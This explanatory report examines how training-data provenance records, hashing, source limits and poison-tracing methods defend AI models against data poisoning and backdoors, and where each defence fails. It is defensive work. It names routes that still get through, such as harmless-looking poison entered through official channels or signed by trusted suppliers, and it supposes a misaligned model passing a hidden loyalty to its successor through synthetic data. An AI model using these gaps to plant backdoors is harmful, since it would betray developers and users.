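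The most reliable check is to re-run one segment of the training. The inspector starts from checkpoint $W_{i-1}$, trains on the data listed for that segment, and compares the result, $\hat{W}_i$, with the developer's next checkpoint, $W_i$:

$$\text{error} = \frac{\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_i \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert \hat{W}_i - W_{i-1} \rVert + \lVert W_i - W_{i-1} \rVert\big)}$$

The error is the distance between the two results divided by how far training normally moves the weights in that segment. If the weights moved 10 units each time and ended up 1 unit apart, the error would be 0.1. Hardware introduces small random differences, so the inspector has to allow some error even for an honest developer.

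The seed and memorisation checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training when the inspector samples 1% of the data, and re-running segments takes more. In tests on a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, the methods detected a training history spliced together from two runs and another with made-up checkpoints.

Choi and colleagues also trained the model on data they left out of the record. In one segment, they added either 50% more text of the same kind or 5% programming code. The memorisation check found nothing, because an inspector can't test examples they don't have. But the weights had moved suspiciously far in that segment, and re-running the segment confirmed that the record was wrong.

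A backdoor would be much harder to find this way. Each segment contained about 490 million tokens, so the 5% addition was roughly 25 million tokens, nearly 60 times as much text as the 250 documents used to plant a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't yet detect small additions or inserted backdoors. The inspector also has to pick the right segment. The run had 18, so re-running five at random would give only a 28% chance of including a single altered segment.

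The method doesn't cover reinforcement learning either, because the model produces much of the data during training and nobody can calculate the seed in advance. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) suggests an alternative called membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to work out whether a particular example was in its training data. This could confirm a suspicion about a known document, but it can't identify unknown ones.

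A company can check its own staff more easily than an outside inspector can, because it controls the computers and can record the data as the model receives it.

### Blocking data that isn't in the record

The software that feeds data to the model can recalculate each file's hash and stop if the file isn't in the signed manifest. Stokes and colleagues describe running this check once before training or continuously as data streams in. If an employee slipped in a file after the filters had run, the check would halt training.

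The employee could still try to add the file through the official process, but that would leave their name on it. They could also alter the loading software, but the company would keep signed hashes of that too. To hide their involvement, they would have to compromise several separate systems, such as the one that trains the model and the one that issues signatures. This is the main reason Davidson includes tamper-proof tracking in Plan A, his highest level of company security. The tracking forces an attacker inside the company to use poisoned data that looks harmless enough to go on record.

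Some datasets now publish hashes with their links. Checking that downloaded files match these hashes also protects against people who buy lapsed domains, unless the attacker already owned the domain when the curator calculated the hash. The check also discards harmless files that a site has resized or compressed since then.

An ordinary web crawl has no earlier version to compare with. A crawler can protect a page's text from later tampering by hashing it when it collects the page, but the page may have been malicious from the start.

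### Limiting what each source can contribute

If the record shows where every document came from, a developer can set rules by source without having to recognise poison. Suppose an attacker needs 250 documents in the training data and the developer accepts no more than five from any site it hasn't verified. The attacker then needs

$$\frac{250}{5} = 50 \text{ sites.}$$

If the developer applies this limit first and then a filter that removes 90% of poisoned documents, the attacker needs 500 sites.

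A limit on the number of pages accepted from each unverified site may not stop an attacker who can set up new sites cheaply. If domains cost $10 each, 50 sites would cost $500. The limit works better if the developer also requires a site to have a long history or an identifiable owner before accepting anything from it. But a strict limit removes a lot of good text. With a limit of five pages, an unverified site with 10,000 useful pages would lose 9,995 of them.

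The limit does even less against attackers who write on other people's sites. Those who post comments are already spreading them over many sites, and those who edit Wikipedia are using a site that most developers would verify. To restrict these attackers, the developer would have to limit how much data comes from each account, but a crawler often can't tell which account wrote what.

The NSA and its partners think that choosing which domains to trust is too arbitrary for web-crawled data, and recommend relying on agreement between sources. For example, a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites. This would stop an attacker who controls only one site, but might favour the Pravda network, whose many sites exist to repeat the same claims. It would also exclude most original writing, which appears in only one place.

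A developer can also judge sources by their effect on the model. In 2017, Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues, in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, described a method for systems that learn from many devices, such as sensors. They group the training data by device and train the model with and without each group. If $D$ is all the untrusted data and $D_i$ is the part from device $i$, they discard $D_i$ when

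$$\text{accuracy}(D \setminus D_i) > \text{accuracy}(D)$$

where $D \setminus D_i$ means the data without that device's contribution. They measure accuracy on a separate set of examples they trust. One poisoned example may have too little effect to notice, but all the examples from one device together have a larger one.

They tested the method on simple classifiers with two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. Compromised devices sent only poisoned examples, and honest devices sent only clean ones. The table shows the average accuracy when each device contributed 50 examples.

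| Compromised devices | No defence | Testing each device | All poison removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85.8% | 83.4% | 93.1% |
| 20% | 62.1% | 72.8% | 93.0% |
| 30% | 50.2% | 73.0% | 92.6% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 83.3% | 92.5% |
| 70% | 50.0% | 56.3% | 91.4% |

The method helped in most cases but never restored full accuracy in this test. With 10% of devices compromised, it did slightly worse than no defence. In another test, where each device sent 100 examples, it stopped helping once half of the devices were compromised. With 1,000 training examples, the method needed about 120 trusted examples to start helping and came close to full accuracy with 280.

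When no trusted data exists, Baracaldo and colleagues set aside half of each device's data for testing. Their small simulation shows why provenance is essential in that case. The poison moved a classifier's dividing line from 0 to 2.84. Removing the poisoned source from the training data brought the line back to −0.20, but measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78% because the test data still contained the attacker's wrong answers. A defender relying on that measurement would have kept the poison. When the researchers also removed the source from the test data, accuracy rose from 82% to 93%. They could do this only because they knew which test examples came from that source.

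This method would work poorly against a backdoor in a language model. Baracaldo and colleagues assumed that the attacker wants to make the model less accurate, and did not test backdoors. A well-made backdoor leaves ordinary accuracy unchanged, so removing the data source it came from would not improve accuracy. The method also trains a new model for every source it tests, which would take far too much computation for a large model with thousands of sources.

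### Giving auditors something to search

In his note for Forethought, Davidson suggests that companies keep all their training data and use it to guide audits of the finished model. Suppose a scanner identifies "silver teapot" as a possible trigger. An auditor could then search the data for the phrase and might find that it occurs in 300 examples, all with Spanish answers and all from one vendor.

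An audit could also start from the data. If an unusual number of examples from one contractor praised the same politician, the auditor would know which politician to name when testing for a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger's unsuccessful auditors lacked that clue.

Recording when each example arrived is useful too. Davidson worries about an attacker who can read the weights partway through training and chooses innocent-looking examples to suit that model. He suggests that companies treat data created during training with extra caution, and use it only if they have tracked and vetted its origin. Without arrival dates, a company couldn't apply this rule.

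### Tracing an attack to its author

After an attack, investigators have to work out which training examples caused it. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021), in *Poison Forensics*, developed a method that starts from one input that activated the attack and the wrong answer it produced. The investigator also needs the model and all its training data. The method then repeats four steps:

1. It estimates how forgetting each training example would change the model, and sorts the examples into two groups with different effects.
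2. It makes a copy of the model forget one group, by fine-tuning the copy to have no opinion about those examples while still answering the rest correctly.
3. It checks whether the copy still gives the attacker's answer with at least as much confidence as before. If so, that group is innocent and the method sets it aside.
4. It divides the remaining examples again, and stops when it can't clear any more of them.

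If $x_a$ is the attacker's input, $y_a$ the wrong answer, $f$ the original model and $f^-$ the copy that has forgotten a group, the test in the third step is

$$\ell\big(f^-(x_a), y_a\big) \leq \ell\big(f(x_a), y_a\big)$$

where $\ell$ is low when a model is confident in the answer. Forgetting clean examples leaves the attack as strong as before or makes it stronger, whereas forgetting the poison weakens it.

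Shan and colleagues tested the method on image classifiers and a malware detector, against six kinds of attack. At least 98.4% of the examples it flagged were poisoned (precision), and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples (recall). It took under two and a half hours in a test with 1.28 million images. An older technique, which estimates the influence of each example separately, had not finished on the same images after 15 days.

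Even a method with high precision can lead to false accusations. In the test with 1.28 million pictures, 10% were poisoned, and precision and recall were both 99.1%. The method would therefore have wrongly flagged roughly 1,150 unpoisoned pictures. If these came from many suppliers, investigators could probably distinguish those suppliers from an attacker with thousands of flagged pictures, but a supplier with only a few pictures would be harder to clear.

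The researchers also tested attackers who prepared for the investigation, and found that trying to evade it weakened the attack far more than it reduced the investigation's precision. In one test, the attacker added harmless examples designed to blur the boundary between clean and poisoned data. Precision fell from 99.8% to 94.1%, but the attack's success rate fell from 99.8% to 21%. Disguising the poison as ordinary data had a similar effect.

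These results don't show that investigators could trace a backdoor in a large language model. The attacks that used triggers poisoned 10% of the training data by default, whereas 250 documents can be less than 0.001% of a pretraining dataset. Investigators also can't start tracing until someone notices a suspicious answer, and an attacker who used a password-activated loyalty carefully might never leave one to find.

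Even a perfect result identifies only the poisoned examples, so investigators need provenance records to find out who supplied them. Shan and colleagues point out that these records must be accurate and tamper-resistant, and they warn of "false flag" attacks designed to make an innocent supplier look guilty. They want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it. A signature from a stolen account can also implicate an innocent person, because it leads to the account's owner.

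Tracing can deter attackers even if it often fails. Against a filter, an attacker can keep trying until something gets through. If each attempt carries a 30% risk of identification, the chance of escaping five times in a row is

$$0.7^5 \approx 17\%.$$

Those odds might deter an employee, who could lose their career or go to prison, but a foreign intelligence service using stolen accounts would have much less to fear.

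### Which attackers can still get through?

The table shows how these uses of provenance apply to each kind of attacker, assuming the developer checks the records as well as keeping them.

| Attacker | What provenance can stop or reveal | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| People who publish or edit web pages | Large numbers of documents from one site | Pages that were already malicious when the crawler collected them |
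| Buyers of lapsed domains | Files that changed after the curator hashed them | Files that changed before then |
| Contractors and data vendors | Changes made after delivery, and which worker supplied each example | Poison that the vendor itself signs |
| Publishers of open weights | Fakes that imitate a known developer | A backdoored model signed by the person who made it |
| Company staff | Unrecorded data and model swaps | Harmless-looking poison added through the official process |
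| State-backed intruders | Changes that the stolen account has no authority to sign | Changes that it does have authority to sign |
| AI systems that write or grade training data | Examples that don't name the model that wrote them | Properly recorded examples from a compromised model |

Most of the failures in the last column involve data that is authentic but malicious. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since somebody recorded the hash, so a file that was already poisoned by then passes the check. A person who downloaded the fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have noticed that OpenAI hadn't signed it, if OpenAI signed its genuine models and the person checked. But if a stranger signs and publishes a backdoored model under their own name, the signature will be valid.

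Trusted signers are a particular problem because their data skips some checks, which makes a trusted vendor a more attractive target than one whose data gets close attention. Requiring a second person to approve each addition would help against a single dishonest employee, but not if the poisoned examples look harmless to the second person.

Synthetic data is even harder to protect by tracking its origin. Suppose a model with a hidden loyalty writes 100,000 training examples for its successor. A good record would accurately name the model, the date and the instructions it received, but it would not reveal the loyalty. If the loyalty could spread by subliminal learning, the text would look harmless too.

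The record becomes useful once somebody discovers that the first model is compromised. The company could then look up everything that model generated and every later model trained on that output. Without the record, the company might have to treat all its recent models as suspect.

### Is full tracking the lasting answer?

Davidson regards audits without a record of the data as a temporary measure for companies to use while they build the tracking system. He also warns that companies may need to start building it well before the danger arrives if research shows that defenders can win only when they have recorded everything.

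Calculating hashes is not a serious obstacle. At an average of four bytes per token, a dataset of 11 trillion tokens takes up about 44 terabytes. One processor hashing a gigabyte a second would finish in about 12 hours, and a company could divide the work among thousands of processors.

Getting every team to use the system is harder. Researchers constantly combine datasets, rewrite examples and try new graders, and one unrecorded route into the training data would give an attacker a way in. For reinforcement learning, the record would also have to include the tasks, every version of the grader and the model's own attempts. Keeping these records slows people down, so staff would be tempted to make exceptions when a deadline was close.

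Auditors want the company to keep everything, but this can also conflict with privacy, because people may ask the company to delete their personal information. The NSA guidance says that companies may need to delete old material. A company could delete the text and keep its hash, so the log would still show that something had been there, but auditors couldn't read the deleted text.

Outside inspection also creates a problem, because the developer has to reveal its data, weights and code. Choi and colleagues suggest that the developer could give the inspector only hashes and supply the full files on a secure computer cluster with no outside connection.

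Some privacy methods also hide the data from the developer. In federated learning, which the NSA guidance recommends for privacy, organisations train a shared model without pooling their data, so there is no central dataset to record. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*, developed a method that traces an attack to the participants responsible instead of to individual examples. They found that existing defences often did little when many participants were malicious or when data differed greatly between participants.

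Web text is the largest gap in Davidson's plan. A complete record would show which web address a document came from and on what day, but not who wrote it or why. The NSA and its partners advise organisations that can't thoroughly check web-crawled data to avoid it until there is a system for establishing trust. Developers of large models are unlikely to follow this advice, because most of their pretraining text comes from the web.

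Davidson's case for tracking is stronger when the attackers are those who worry him most, namely insiders, intruders and misaligned AI systems. They would probably want to tamper with the later stages of training, where a company can know every supplier. Tracking would force them to leave their poisoned data on record, where filters and auditors might find it. The chance of that may be small, since the filters tested in *Insider Training* mostly missed poison that didn't mention its target openly. Full tracking therefore looks necessary for a lasting defence against these attackers, but companies would also need better ways to examine the recorded data.

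### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

Companies have made the most progress in signing finished models. On April 4, 2025, Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues announced a free tool that can sign models of any size and format (*Launch of Model Signing v1.0*, 2025). The tool came from a project run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, and the project's leaders came from Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer. Google (2025) says the tool lets users verify that an application is running exactly the model its developers created.

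According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has used the same standard to sign all its own models in its online catalogue since March 2025. OpenSSF reports that it has also built signing into Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

These signatures protect models from tampering after publication, but do not show what data went into them. The Coalition for Secure AI describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a company signs the finished model as a single object. At the next, it links each model's signature to those of the models and datasets that model depends on. At the highest, it keeps a detailed record of development, and software rejects models that break the company's rules. In September 2025 the coalition wrote that the OpenSSF tool could sign models, and that later releases would support signed claims about their origins.

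In a 2025 conference talk, Maruseac, who works on Google's open-source security team, described a system that could list every model trained on a poisoned dataset before anyone deployed them. He presented it as a vision, with some of its parts already available, so a company that discovered a poisoned dataset could not yet rely on it to find every affected model.

Government guidance is voluntary. On May 22, 2025, the NSA and its partners released advice on securing AI data, and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, encouraged federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The advice is mainly for organisations that use AI in their work, and it tells them to consider requiring suppliers to certify formally that their data and models contain no known compromised data. A supplier could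 honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset containing 250 undiscovered poisoned documents.

The guidance recommends adding enough clean data to outnumber the poisoned data, so that the model "forgets" the poison. Later experiments by Souly and colleagues count against this advice, at least for simple backdoors.

The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training. This rule has applied to newly released models since August 2025. The summary may help copyright holders find out whether a developer used their work, but it doesn't include a hash of each document, so outsiders can't use it to check whether someone added 250 more documents.

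The leading laboratories publish less detail about their data than a provenance record would contain. Anthropic, for example, names only broad categories, such as public web information and synthetic data. It is also involved in developing these standards through an employee who co-chairs the technical steering committee of the Coalition for Secure AI. Neither fact shows whether Anthropic keeps a tamper-proof record of everything its models train on. Davidson suspected that the leading companies were still on Plan C in January 2026. If that is right, they did not yet reliably prevent model swaps, which is simpler than tracking all their data.
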